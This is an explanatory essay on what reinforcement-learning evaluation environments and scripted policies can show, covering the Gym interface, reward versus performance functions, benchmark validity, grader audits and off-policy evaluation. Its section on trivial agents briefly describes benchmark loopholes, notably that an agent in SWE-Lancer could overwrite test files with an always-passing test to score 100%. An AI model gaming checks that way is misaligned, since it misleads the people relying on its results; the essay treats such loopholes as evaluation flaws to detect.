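# What evaluation environments can and cannot show about learned policies

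## What do an environment, a policy and a benchmark score consist of?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions. After each action, its surroundings change and it receives a number that rates the result. A policy is any rule that chooses actions from the observations so far. It acts step by step in an environment, a program that researchers usually build themselves. The environment may simulate a board game or a robot arm, for example, or open a real computer terminal. Researchers use environments both to train policies and to evaluate them. Many tests of language models that work as agents, typing commands and calling tools, now take this form.

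People who build an evaluation environment often test the task by running a few hand-written policies in it before any trained model. These runs produce scores in the same units as a trained model's, and readers can easily take them as findings about trained models. Whether the scores support such findings depends on what they measure.

### Reset and step

The usual interface goes back to *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), which presented a toolkit of games and control problems that all work through the same few functions. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the toolkit's maintained successor, a library of the same name.

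A program interacts with an environment almost entirely through two functions, `reset` and `step`. `reset` begins an episode by putting the environment into a starting state, and returns the first observation and a dictionary named `info`. Only `step` advances the simulation, taking an action and moving forward by one step. According to the Farama Foundation's *Env*, the reference page for the interface, `step` returns the next observation, the reward for the action, two flags named `terminated` and `truncated`, and `info`. The `info` dictionary holds diagnostics, which can include variables missing from the observation, so an evaluator has to decide whether the policy may read it.

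The interface is based on the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation. A state is the complete description of the simulated world at one moment, and an observation is what the policy sees of it. Towers and colleagues map the two functions onto this model. `reset` draws a state from a distribution of starting states and returns an observation of it. `step` takes an action, draws the next state from a distribution that depends on the current state and the action, and returns an observation of the new state and the reward for the transition.

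In an invented task, a courier has to reach the exit of a building. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the exit adds 10. The courier can take a short route of 3 steps and break a vase on the way, or a long route of 5 steps without breaking anything. On the short route, the three calls to `step` return rewards of −1, −1 and 9, and the third call also sets `terminated` to true.

### How an episode ends

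Termination means that the simulation has reached a state that ends the task, such as the courier standing at the exit or a walking robot having fallen down. Truncation means that something outside the task, usually a step limit, cut the episode short. Gym originally used a single flag, `done`, for both. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why version 0.26 split it in two.

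Code that treats terminal and truncated states alike trains learning algorithms on wrong estimates of future reward. The right estimate after a terminal state is zero, because no more reward can come, but more could have come after a truncated state, so the algorithm should use its own estimate of how much. In July 2022 the foundation checked the top four tutorials in a Google search for "DQN tutorial" (DQN, the deep Q-network, is a widely used learning algorithm) and found that one of them handled the difference correctly.

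The choice of ending also changes which behaviour earns the most reward. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, a policy loses nothing by crossing the line on a path that would soon crash the car, because nothing after the finish affects the reward. If the finish is a truncation, training favours driving as though the race continued, which earns somewhat less reward within those laps but keeps the car on the road.

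Some time limits are part of the task, as in a game of fixed length, and running out of time then counts as termination. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* says that the observation must then include the time remaining, because otherwise the policy can receive the same observation in two situations with quite different futures.

### Policy, trajectory and expected return

Neither `reset` nor `step` contains a policy. Brockman and colleagues left it out on purpose so that users could build agents in whatever style they liked, a decision they explain under the heading "Environments, not agents". In the example loop in the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage*, one line picks an action at random, and users replace that line with their own policy.

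*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a policy as a mapping from past observations to a probability distribution over actions. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on a single action. The definition covers any such mapping, however it was produced, so a three-line program and a neural network with billions of parameters both qualify. In *EvoPolicyGym*, a benchmark in which language models write policies as programs, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) make the policy's memory explicit. The policy takes the current observation and an internal state, and returns an action and an updated internal state. For a language-model agent, the internal state is roughly the text accumulated in its context.

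Running a policy from `reset` to the end of an episode produces a trajectory, the record of observations, actions and rewards in order. The return is the sum of the rewards, which is 7 for the courier's short way and 5 for the long way. The courier task uses no discount, but many researchers discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, for some γ below 1. With γ at 0.9 and steps counted from 0, the two returns would be about 5.4 and 2.5.

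A single return may owe a good deal to luck, so theory works with an average over all the trajectories that could occur. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts of the field, writes the probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π as

P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ [ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

and the expected return as

J(π) = E[ R(τ) ], with τ drawn from P(τ | π).

Here s is a state, a is an action and R(τ) is the return of the trajectory. (If the policy sees only observations instead of the full state, π depends on those.) The term ρ₀ gives the probability of each starting state. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small test environments on grids, and in one of them a supervisor is present from the start of an episode with probability one half. The term P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each next state, given the current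 state and action. Another of the gridworlds has a tile that, half the time, stops the agent for the rest of the episode. The term π(aₜ | sₜ) gives the probability that the policy chooses each action in the current state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the value function as the expected return from a fixed starting state, and J is the average of that function over starting states.

The courier task has one starting state and responds deterministically, so one episode gives the exact J of a policy that always takes the same way. If the policy instead chooses at random, taking the short way with probability p, its expected return is 7p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 2p. At p = 0.5 the expected return is 6, although each episode returns either 5 or 7.

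The environment supplies ρ₀, P and the rewards, but the formula has no value without a policy π. The courier who always takes the long way has a J, and so does the one who tosses a coin, but the courier task alone has none. The nearest equivalent is the highest J that any policy could reach, and a given policy may fall short of that by any amount.

### Reward and performance

The reward is what the designer wrote into the program, and it can omit something the designer cares about, as the courier's reward omits the vase. Leike and colleagues therefore give each environment a second function, the performance function, which scores what the designers want and is hidden from the agent. They call a problem a robustness problem if the two functions agree and a specification problem if they differ.

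One of their specification problems is a close relative of the courier's. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, and a box stands in the way. Pushing the box into a corner costs nothing in reward but 10 in performance, because nobody can get it out again; pushing it up against a wall costs 5. For the courier, let the performance function take the return and deduct 8 for the vase. The script Careful always goes the long way, and the script Careless always goes the short way:

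| Policy | Steps | Return | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Careless | 3 | 7 | −1 |

Careless scores 2 higher than Careful on reward but 6 lower on performance. A courier's expected performance is 5 − 6p, which is 2 for the coin-tossing courier, so raising p increases the expected return and lowers the expected performance.

A performance function measures more than safety. As Leike and colleagues note, an agent that does no harm because it does nothing can score below one that reaches the goal unsafely. If the courier stands still for a whole episode under their limit of 100 steps, its return and performance are both −100, far below Careless's −1. They also warn that each of their performance functions is specific to one environment and may not apply to other cases of the same problem. Outside a constructed environment, there may be no performance function at all.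 What people want is then only implicit, and even the designer has no formula for it.

### What a benchmark score estimates

A benchmark score is an estimate of J, or of its counterpart under a performance function, from a finite number of episodes. Brockman and colleagues define final performance as the average reward per episode after learning is complete. Wang and colleagues report the mean return over 32 held-out cases for each environment. Many benchmarks for language models use a grader that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, so J is the probability that the policy succeeds.

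Averages over few episodes are noisy. For the coin-tossing courier, 32 episodes leave a standard error of about 0.18 on the mean return and about 0.53 on the mean performance. More episodes shrink these errors, but J itself can change with the protocol, the set of choices under which the episodes are run.

The step limit is one such choice. If the courier has at most 4 steps, Careful never arrives and its return drops from 5 to −4, while Careless still collects 7. Careless now leads on performance too, with −1 against Careful's −4, although neither script has changed.

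A benchmark score also depends on seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random draws. The Farama Foundation advises users to pass a seed to `reset` once, right after creating the environment, and not again. If an evaluator passes the same seed before every episode, the random number generator restarts each time, and the score averages over only one starting situation, no matter how many episodes are run. The environment's seed does not control the policy's own randomness. Even when the library samples the actions, the user has to set a separate seed for them.

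A benchmark score also depends on the version of the environment. Brockman and colleagues held that results from before and after a change are not comparable, and promised a new version number for every change. Gymnasium keeps this convention. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026) record that the taxi-driving environment moved to version 4 in April 2026 because its rain setting had not behaved as documented. With that setting on, a version 3 score comes from a slightly different environment than a version 4 score.

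A language model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. Wang and colleagues treat the model and harness as one unit, so their leaderboard ranks model-harness pairs. They ran GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's Codex and three other models through Anthropic's Claude Code, and did not equalise token use or context handling. A difference in score between GPT-5.5 and the other models could therefore come from the model or from the harness.

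With all of this held fixed, the score still depends largely on the policy. On the car-racing environment, GPT-5.5's program averaged 604 over the held-out cases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's averaged 25, and a policy that chose actions uniformly at random averaged −30. All three had the same track generator and reward. In Harbor, the official harness for the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, the user specifies the dataset and the agent as separate command-line arguments. Changing the agent argument produces a new score on the same tasks and tests.

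### Where a policy's behaviour comes from

Policies differ mainly in where they come from. A scripted policy is one whose behaviour a person wrote down in advance. The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documents a simulated moon landing that comes with a scripted policy, a hand-written rule that brings the craft down by firing its engines. The uniform random policy is also scripted, because someone chose its probabilities.

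A reference policy, which many papers call an oracle, is a script that carries out the intended solution. A terminal task in Harbor, for example, consists of an instruction, a container for the work and a test script that acts as the grader. The task's author can also add a file of commands that solve it. Meridian Labs' *Agents and Solvers* describes a component that executes this file in place of a model. In the courier task, Careful is the reference policy because it takes the long way, as the designer intended.

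A no-op policy is a script that does nothing. Its score is the floor, the least that the grader should award. In Lunar Lander, it picks action 0, which fires no engine. The gridworlds of Leike and colleagues only allow moves in four directions, so a script has to walk into a wall at every step to stay where it is.

A learned policy gets its behaviour from training. A person chooses the form of the network and the training procedure, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the parameters, the numbers that determine which action follows which observation. Training passes through many settings of these parameters, and each setting is a policy with its own J. An evaluation runs one of these policies, called the checkpoint.

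You can't tell from a return whether a policy was trained or written by hand. A trained network that took the long way in every episode would take the same steps as Careful and earn the same return of 5. But whoever wrote Careful knew its route before running it, while whoever trained the network had to run it to find out which route it took.

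## What can an environment and its scripted policies show before any model is run?

An environment's code determines which situations can arise and what reward each brings, so a reader can work out much from the code before running any policy. In the courier task, every route to the exit takes at least 3 steps, so no policy can get a higher return than Careless's 7, and no policy that leaves the vase intact can get a higher return than Careful's 5. Breaking the vase therefore raises the best possible return by 2 points. If the designer deducted more than 2 points for a broken vase, the longer route would have the higher return.

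These incentives are the same for every courier, so we can't infer from them which way any one courier goes. Designers also run scripts to check whether the task and its grader work as intended.

### Solving an environment exactly

In a small environment with known probabilities, dynamic programming finds the best policy. The value of a state is the highest expected return that any policy can earn from there on, and it satisfies

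V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

where r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. For the courier, γ is 1 and the calculation starts at the exit, where the value is 0 because no more reward can come. A position one step from the exit has value 9, a position two steps away has value 8, and so on back to the start, where the short way is worth 7 and the long way 5. The optimal policy takes the best action in each state, so in this task it behaves like Careless.

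Most environments have too many states for the full calculation, but designers can often do part of it. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The foundation's software turns a level into a graph, with states as nodes and the actions that connect them as edges. Sequences of moves that end in the same state share a node, which keeps the graph compact. The foundation can use the graph to calculate the probability that a player wins by choosing moves at random, which is exactly 1 in 355 for the first level of one public game. Exploration stops at a limit on time or size, but an incomplete graph still gives bounds on the probability.

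Some larger tasks are structured enough to solve exactly. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) describe a method for building purchasing and manufacturing tasks, in which an agent typically has to fill customers' orders at the lowest cost. They write each task as an optimisation problem and pass it to a solver, a program that looks for the best solution and can prove that no better one exists. They generate the instruction, environment, reference solution and grader from the solved problem. The resulting benchmark, ERP-Bench, has 300 tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders and stock.

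The solver proves what the lowest cost is, but there are usually several ways to reach it. If two suppliers offer the same product at the same price and delivery time, the grader accepts an order from either. The method also rejects tasks without a proof. Rana and Ivanov discarded 732 drafts as infeasible, but the solver had run out of time on 457 of them, so some of those may have had a solution.

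ERP-Bench's scoring rules rank a cheap plan that breaks an explicit constraint below a more expensive plan that meets every constraint. An agent can earn up to 100 points: 25 for respecting the task's constraints, 60 for reaching the lowest cost and 15 for keeping related records linked. If it breaks one explicit constraint, it gets no points for cost or records.

### Reference policies and solvability

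Rana and Ivanov carry out the solver's solutions in Odoo and grade the results, because a proof about the optimisation problem doesn't guarantee that the task in Odoo works. The translation from one to the other may contain mistakes. The solutions get full reward on all 300 tasks.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, provide terms for what such a run establishes. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist rests on two conditions:

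- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark targets.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task.

They applied the checklist, which also covers how developers report results, to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

A reference policy that gets full marks supports one direction of each condition: the task can be solved, and the grader accepts at least one correct solution. The checklist therefore recommends that developers supply an automatic solver with their tasks.

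*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a task only if a reference solution passes it. The benchmark tests whether agents use items such as signed web links before they expire and without changing a byte. Each of its 33 tasks comes from a template, and a seed sets the details, such as the content of access tokens and small variations in timing. All 33 reference solutions passed on each of ten seeds, 330 episodes in total. Using several seeds helps catch templates that produce a solvable task only some of the time.

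*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) applies the same rule to tasks from the finance departments of construction companies, such as coding invoices and checking payroll forms. The reference policy necessarily scores 1.0 on all forty tasks of the main suite, because a task enters the suite only if its reference policy scores 1.0. This result doesn't extend to the rest of the benchmark, which has 1,014 task specifications, most of them still without a working grader.

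A failed reference run is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the task, the environment, the grader or the script itself. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) applies company-style security rules to the 89 terminal tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in a framework called Boundary-Bench. Under the strictest rules, an agent has no administrator rights, can reach only approved network addresses and can write to only a few folders. The benchmark's own reference solutions still passed on 50 tasks. For 32 of the other 39, the researchers wrote a new solution that obeyed the rules. The remaining 7 have no permitted solution, because the rules forbid something that the task requires. To show that a task was impossible, the researchers therefore needed an argument about the rules as well as a failed script.

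A successful reference run can also go out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, no longer worked because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. As a result, OSWorld underestimated one agent's performance on these tasks by 28 percentage points. Rerunning the reference solutions periodically would probably catch such changes.

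Even a current reference solution tests the grader on only one way of solving the task. Davidovich and colleagues reviewed runs in which an agent had reached the goal but the grader had reported a failure, and traced the errors to graders that required incidental details. They repaired the graders of five tasks. On one of these tasks, the success rate of the twelve agents under the strictest rules rose from 0% to 80.6%.

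A reference policy also leaves the instruction untested, because a script doesn't read it. If the instruction omitted a necessary fact, the script's score would be the same. A reference policy doesn't test how a harness presents its tools either, because whoever writes the script puts each call in the form that the harness expects. An early version of Srivastava's harness offered every tool through a single general command. One model adapted to this, while another tried to call the tools by their own names and scored near zero.

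### Policies that do nothing or act at random

The no-op policy tests the two validity conditions in the opposite direction. If it scores above zero, either the starting state already satisfies the grader or the task counts inaction as success. Srivastava reports a no-op score of 0.00 on all forty tasks, and Rana and Ivanov report zero on all 300 tasks. A zero is not guaranteed, because an agent that orders nothing breaks no rule about which suppliers to use, and a grader could give it credit for that.

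τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, fails this check. The agent works for an airline or a shop, talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct response leaves the database as it was. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

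The impossible requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. On these tasks the grader checks that the database hasn't changed, so it passes both an agent that looks up the fare rules and refuses and an agent that says nothing. Zhu and colleagues count this against task validity because an agent can pass without knowing anything about airline tickets. The two percentages don't show that the GPT-4o agent was less capable than a silent one. The silent agent fails every task that requires a change, and the GPT-4o agent may have passed a different set of tasks. Separate results for possible and impossible requests would show the difference.

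Other trivial agents are worth trying besides the no-op policy. In another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of shop tasks, the grader checks the agent's reply for certain text from the database, so an agent that prints the entire database passes all of these tasks. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% by replacing them with a test that always passes.

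An agent that acts can still succeed by luck, so the no-op score of zero doesn't confirm, as Srivastava claims, that agents can't solve any of the forty tasks by accident. A random policy tests for lucky successes directly. The ARC Prize Foundation runs random play on its games for up to 1,000,000 steps and requires that every level after the first remain unbeaten. It also requires that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. First levels serve as tutorials, and the foundation accepts an occasional lucky win there, which explains how a level with odds of 1 in 355 could stay in.

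Such a small probability is hard to confirm by sampling alone. If an attempt takes 100 steps, 1,000,000 steps make 10,000 attempts. If all of them fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of success is about 3 in 10,000, which is still three times the threshold. The graph of reachable states can give a tighter bound.

An uninformed policy can also do better than random actions. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) ran small neural networks with random weights and no training on five small physics tasks from Gym that researchers had long used to compare learning algorithms. They tested 10,000 networks for each of three network designs, with 20 episodes per network. In CartPole, where the policy has to balance a pole on a moving cart, more than 3% of the networks with the simplest design averaged above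 195 out of 200, the score at which the task counts as solved.

If a fraction p of random networks solves a task, the chance of finding at least one solution among N networks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.03 and N = 100, this is about 95%, so a learning algorithm that needs 100 tries to solve CartPole has done no better than guessing. A network with fixed weights has an advantage over random actions because it responds to the same observation in the same way each time, and some of these responses happen to keep the pole up.

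Guessing worked less well on the other four tasks. A random network reached the solved score only on MountainCarContinuous, where the best average was 96.1 and the required score was 90.

### Putting scores on a common scale

With a floor and a reference score in hand, an evaluator can put results from different tasks on one scale:

normalised score = (S − S_floor) / (S_reference − S_floor)

Here S is the policy's own score. A result of 0 means the policy matches the floor, and 1 means it matches the reference policy. With the silent agent's 38% as the floor on τ-bench's airline tasks and 100% as the reference, the GPT-4o agent's 35% becomes about −0.05.

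The choice of floor can affect a normalized score as much as the policy does. When the courier's limit is 100 steps, standing still gives a floor of −100. With Careful's 5 as the reference, Careless's −1 becomes 99/105, or about 0.94. If the designer shortens the limit to 10 steps, the floor rises to −10 and Careless's score drops to 9/15, or 0.60, even though Careless still walks the same route and breaks the same vase. The score of 0.94 is close to the reference's score of 1 only because the floor is so low.

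A normalised score can also exceed 1. When return is normalised instead of performance, with a limit of 100 steps, Careless scores 107/105, or about 1.02, because the reference policy follows the designer's intention and doesn't collect the highest reward.

The ARC Prize Foundation anchors its scale to people instead of a script. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation ranks those who complete a level by how few actions they needed. The person at the upper median sets the baseline h. An agent that takes a actions then scores

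(h / a)²

on that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight: in a game of five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

Agents with quite different abilities can get similar scores. An agent that finishes all five levels of the game with twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, while one that matches the human on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 20%.

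The foundation also released a scripted policy that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recordings of human play. This confirms that the public games are solvable. It also shows that a program can score perfectly on them without being able to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, so the foundation leaves them out of its official results.

### Scripts that differ in one behaviour

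A reference policy and a no-op policy differ in almost everything they do, so a grader can easily tell them apart and still miss the behaviour the benchmark is about. To test whether the grader detects that behaviour, a designer needs two scripts that differ in it but are alike in most other respects.

Careful and Careless are such a pair. A grader that only checks whether the courier reached the exit gives both scripts a 1. The return separates them but ranks Careless first, so only the performance function gives the right order. If a measure scores the two scripts equally or ranks them in the wrong order, a trained model's score on it can't be evidence of care with vases.

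CFAgentBench has a rule that needs the same kind of test. In many of its tasks, an agent has to prepare a payment and then wait for a person to approve it. An agent that sends the payment fails, even if the amount and recipient are correct. Neither the reference policy nor the no-op policy sends any money, so neither tests this rule. A script that did everything else correctly and then sent the payment would test it.

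Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, builds tests of this kind for graders. Chen calls them known-answer controls, because the correct verdict on each episode is known in advance. They are easiest to follow in τ-bench, whose grader compares the final database with the correct one and also looks for certain required text in the agent's replies. Chen's controls have three requirements:

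- The grader must fail an episode in which the agent accomplishes nothing, and also one in which it states the required text without making the required changes to the database.
- The grader must pass the reference solution.
- The grader must accept a legitimate alternative spelling of the required text.

A contrasting script outputs the right words but changes nothing in the environment. A grader that checked only the text would pass both this script and the reference solution.

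Chen combined the controls with five checks on whether grading disturbs the environment or depends on the order of episodes. To test them, Chen planted each of 21 faults in the graders for τ-bench's shop tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial task set. Of the 63 combinations, 57 measurably changed the grader's behaviour, and the checks caught 54 of these. The three misses all came from the same fault, which makes the grader hide its internal errors.

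Only the controls that should fail caught graders that ignored the database or passed everything. Requiring the reference solution to pass caught no fault that the other checks missed. A grader that passes everything, for example, also passes the reference solution. But Chen designed the faults, so these results don't predict how many unknown faults the checks would catch.

### Replay and determinism

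A replay test runs the same actions from the same starting state more than once and compares the results. If the results match, the environment is deterministic along that path. If they differ, something outside the recorded actions affected the episode, such as the computer's real clock, an unseeded random number or a live website.

Srivastava removes these influences by giving each application a fixed clock and a fixed seed. An automatic check builds each application's starting state twice and requires the two copies to match byte for byte. The ARC Prize Foundation replays recordings of both won and lost games. A replay covers only the states on its own path, so the foundation also runs a million random steps to look for crashes and other defects that the recordings would miss.

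A deterministic environment makes the source of variation in later results easier to find. On CFAgentBench's forty tasks, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 67% of single attempts but passed only 38% of the tasks on all five attempts, even though it was set to choose the most likely output every time. Srivastava attributes the variation to the servers that ran the model.

An evaluator can also use replay to regrade old episodes, but needs a record of the agent's actions and an environment that can be reset to run them. Chen tried to apply the grader checks to a second benchmark and failed, because an outside program couldn't reconstruct the correct final state from the benchmark's logs.

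### The τ-bench grader audit

Chen needed replay to correct an earlier study. That study had 4,320 episodes on 30 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with four agents and six models playing the customer. The recorded success rate was 94.3%.

The fault came from the way τ-bench's reward function finds the correct final database. The function first takes a hash (a short code computed from the contents) of the database the agent left. It then resets the database, runs the reference solution and compares a second hash with the first. The verdict it returns is correct, but the function doesn't put the agent's database back afterwards, so the environment still holds the reference solution's result.

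Chen's harness graded each episode separately after the session had ended. By then the database contained the reference solution's result, so the harness compared that result with itself. As a result, 4,194 of the 4,320 episodes passed the database check.

Chen recovered the right verdicts by replaying each agent's recorded actions on a clean database. All 33,402 tool responses matched the recorded ones character for character. The replay also reproduced the original verdicts in the 137 episodes where the agent had run out of steps and the faulty path had not been used. After the correction, 2,883 episodes passed the database check, and overall success fell to 65.5%. The correction changed 1,244 successes to failures and no failures to successes.

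The size of the drop differed between agents, which changed their order:

| Agent | Success before | Success after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | about 64% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 |

Neither ranking establishes a single best agent. Before the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led Qwen3.7-Plus by 0.28 points, with a 95% interval of −0.82 to 1.38. Afterwards, Qwen3.7-Plus led Qwen3.8-Max by 1.20 points, with an interval of −3.54 to 5.95. The data do support a change in the leading group, because both Qwen models' corrected scores exceed DeepSeek's by more than the margin of error. The comparison covers only 30 tasks, and all the models were served through one provider.

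Chen describes the fault as an integration failure. It arises from a side effect in τ-bench's reward function combined with a second reading of the database by Chen's harness. τ-bench's own runner uses the returned verdict and doesn't read the database again, so the fault doesn't affect its scores.

A very simple script reproduces the problem. Chen constructed an episode in which the agent changes nothing and says goodbye, and it passed the faulty harness's database check. The reference policy would have passed with or without the fault, so a developer who ran only that policy would not have noticed the problem.

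## Why does a scripted policy's score not tell us how a trained model will behave?

Careful scores 5 on performance and Careless scores −1. Suppose someone trains a neural network on the courier task. Before anyone runs the network, the designer wants to know how often it will break the vase.

A script's score estimates J for that script, whose behaviour its author chose. A network's behaviour comes from its training, which normally doesn't involve the scripts unless the network is trained to copy one. Careful and Careless would score 5 and −1 whatever the network learned, so we can't infer from their scores what it learned.

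Here are three possible results. Each trained courier takes the short way with a different probability p:

| Probability of the short way | Expected return | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.90 | −0.70 |
| 0.50 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 5.10 | 4.70 |

The first courier breaks the vase in 19 of 20 episodes, and the last breaks it in one of 20. Everything the designer has measured so far is consistent with either courier.

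The scripts limit the expected performance of any courier that always takes one of the two routes to between −1, if it always breaks the vase, and 5, if it never does. But running the scripts more often doesn't narrow that range.

### The performance difference lemma

The performance difference lemma gives an exact formula for the gap between two policies' scores. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved it for discounted rewards in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites their paper as one of the first to state the lemma and notes that versions for episodes with a fixed number of steps are now common.

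The formula uses the advantage of an action, which compares the action with what a given policy π would have done:

A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

V_π(s) is the expected total from state s onwards if π chooses every action. Q_π(s, a) is the expected total if the first action is a and π chooses all the later ones. A negative advantage means that a is worse than leaving the choice to π. For a second policy π′, the episodic form of the lemma is

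J(π′) − J(π) = E[ Σₜ A_π(sₜ, aₜ) ], with the trajectory drawn from π′.

The proof starts from the fact that the advantage of the action at step t equals, on average, the reward at that step plus V_π(sₜ₊₁) − V_π(sₜ). Adding these terms over an episode cancels every V_π except the first, which leaves the return minus V_π(s₀). The return averages J(π′), and V_π(s₀) averages J(π) because both policies start from the same distribution of states.

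The lemma applies to performance as well as reward, provided that the designer charges the 8 points for the vase at the step that breaks it. Let π be Careful and treat the choice of route as a single action at the start. Careful gets 5 from there, and the short way gets −1, so the short way has an advantage of −6. The long way has an advantage of 0, because it is what Careful would have done anyway. A trained courier that takes the short way with probability 0.95 therefore scores

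5 + 0.95 × (−6) = 5 − 5.7 = −0.70.

Starting from Careless gives the same answer. The long way then has an advantage of +6, and −1 + 0.05 × 6 is also −0.70.

The designer can get the −6 by running the two scripts in the simulator or by working it out from the code. The 0.95 is a property of the network's parameters and appears nowhere in the environment or the scripts, so the designer can learn it only from the trained network. With 100 episodes, the standard error on p is about 0.02, which makes the standard error on performance about 0.13.

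*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the lemma as expressing the difference between two policies in terms of differences in their individual actions. The expectation is taken over the states that the new policy visits, which may include states that the script never reaches.

Suppose the short way also passes a lift, that jamming the lift loses the courier 20 points, and that a trained courier on the short way jams it with probability q. Its expected performance is then 5 − p(6 + 20q). With p at 0.95, that is −0.70 if q is 0 and −10.2 if q is 0.5. An evaluator who saved time by giving the trained network the observations from Careful's run and recording its choices would learn p, because Careful passes the point where the two routes divide, but would learn nothing about q, because Careful never sees the lift.

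Kakade and Langford call this problem a measure mismatch. The mismatch matters little when the new policy differs from the old one in only a small fraction of its choices, because the two then visit mostly the same states. The designer doesn't know whether a trained network differs that little until somebody has looked at what it does.

### Estimating a trained policy's score from a script's log

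Running a new policy can be expensive or dangerous, for example when it chooses medical treatments. Statisticians have therefore developed methods, called off-policy evaluation, for estimating its score from episodes that a different policy produced. It seems that we could use these methods to estimate a trained model's score from a script's episodes.

The simplest method is importance weighting. As Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the evaluator multiplies the return of each logged episode by

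w = ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ) ]

and takes the average. Here π is the trained policy and π_b is the policy that produced the log. An episode that the trained policy would produce more often than the logging policy gets a weight above 1, and one that it would produce less often gets a weight below 1.

The method needs overlap, which means the logging policy must have had some chance of taking any action the trained policy might take in the same situation. *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls some overlap "fundamentally necessary" for off-policy evaluation.

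Careful never takes the short way, so every episode in its log is a long trip with a performance of 5 and a weight of 0.05/1. The weighted average for the first trained courier is therefore 0.25, while the true value is −0.70. The average would still be 0.25 if the penalty for breaking the vase were 800 points instead of 8, because the log contains no information about short trips.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) derives the size of this error for problems with one decision per episode, such as choosing which product to recommend to a customer. The bias is the negative of the expected reward from the actions that the logging policy never takes. For the courier, that is −(0.95 × −1), or 0.95, which is the gap between −0.70 and 0.25. Collecting more episodes from Careful would not change this bias.

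The error can also mislead someone who uses the log to choose a policy. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which rewards lie between −1 and 0. A good policy scores −0.1, and a bad one scores −0.7 but takes unlogged actions 60% of the time. The estimator in effect gives each unlogged action a reward of 0, the highest possible, so it may select the bad policy even with unlimited data.

They study three remedies, in which an evaluator forbids actions that the log doesn't contain, fills in estimated rewards for them, or considers only policies that rarely take them. The first would replace the trained courier with one that can't take the short way, and the third would exclude the trained courier. The second is easy here, because running Careless supplies the missing −1. But once the evaluator knows that the two routes are worth 5 and −1, the log adds no further information, and only p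 is still unknown.

### A script that sometimes takes the short way

A designer can create overlap by making the script random. Suppose that a script takes the long way with probability 0.9 and the short way with probability 0.1. For the courier with p = 0.95, a short trip has a weight of 0.95/0.1 = 9.5 and a long trip has a weight of 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. The expected weighted performance is

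0.1 × 9.5 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.056 × 5 = −0.95 + 0.25 = −0.70,

which is correct.

In 100 logged episodes, about ten short trips carry 95% of the total weight, so most of the log adds little to the estimate. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, the number of episodes from the trained policy itself that would give an equally precise estimate. A standard approximation divides the number of logged episodes by the average squared weight. That average is 0.1 × 9.5² + 0.9 × 0.056², or about 9.03, so 100 logged episodes have an effective sample size of about 11.

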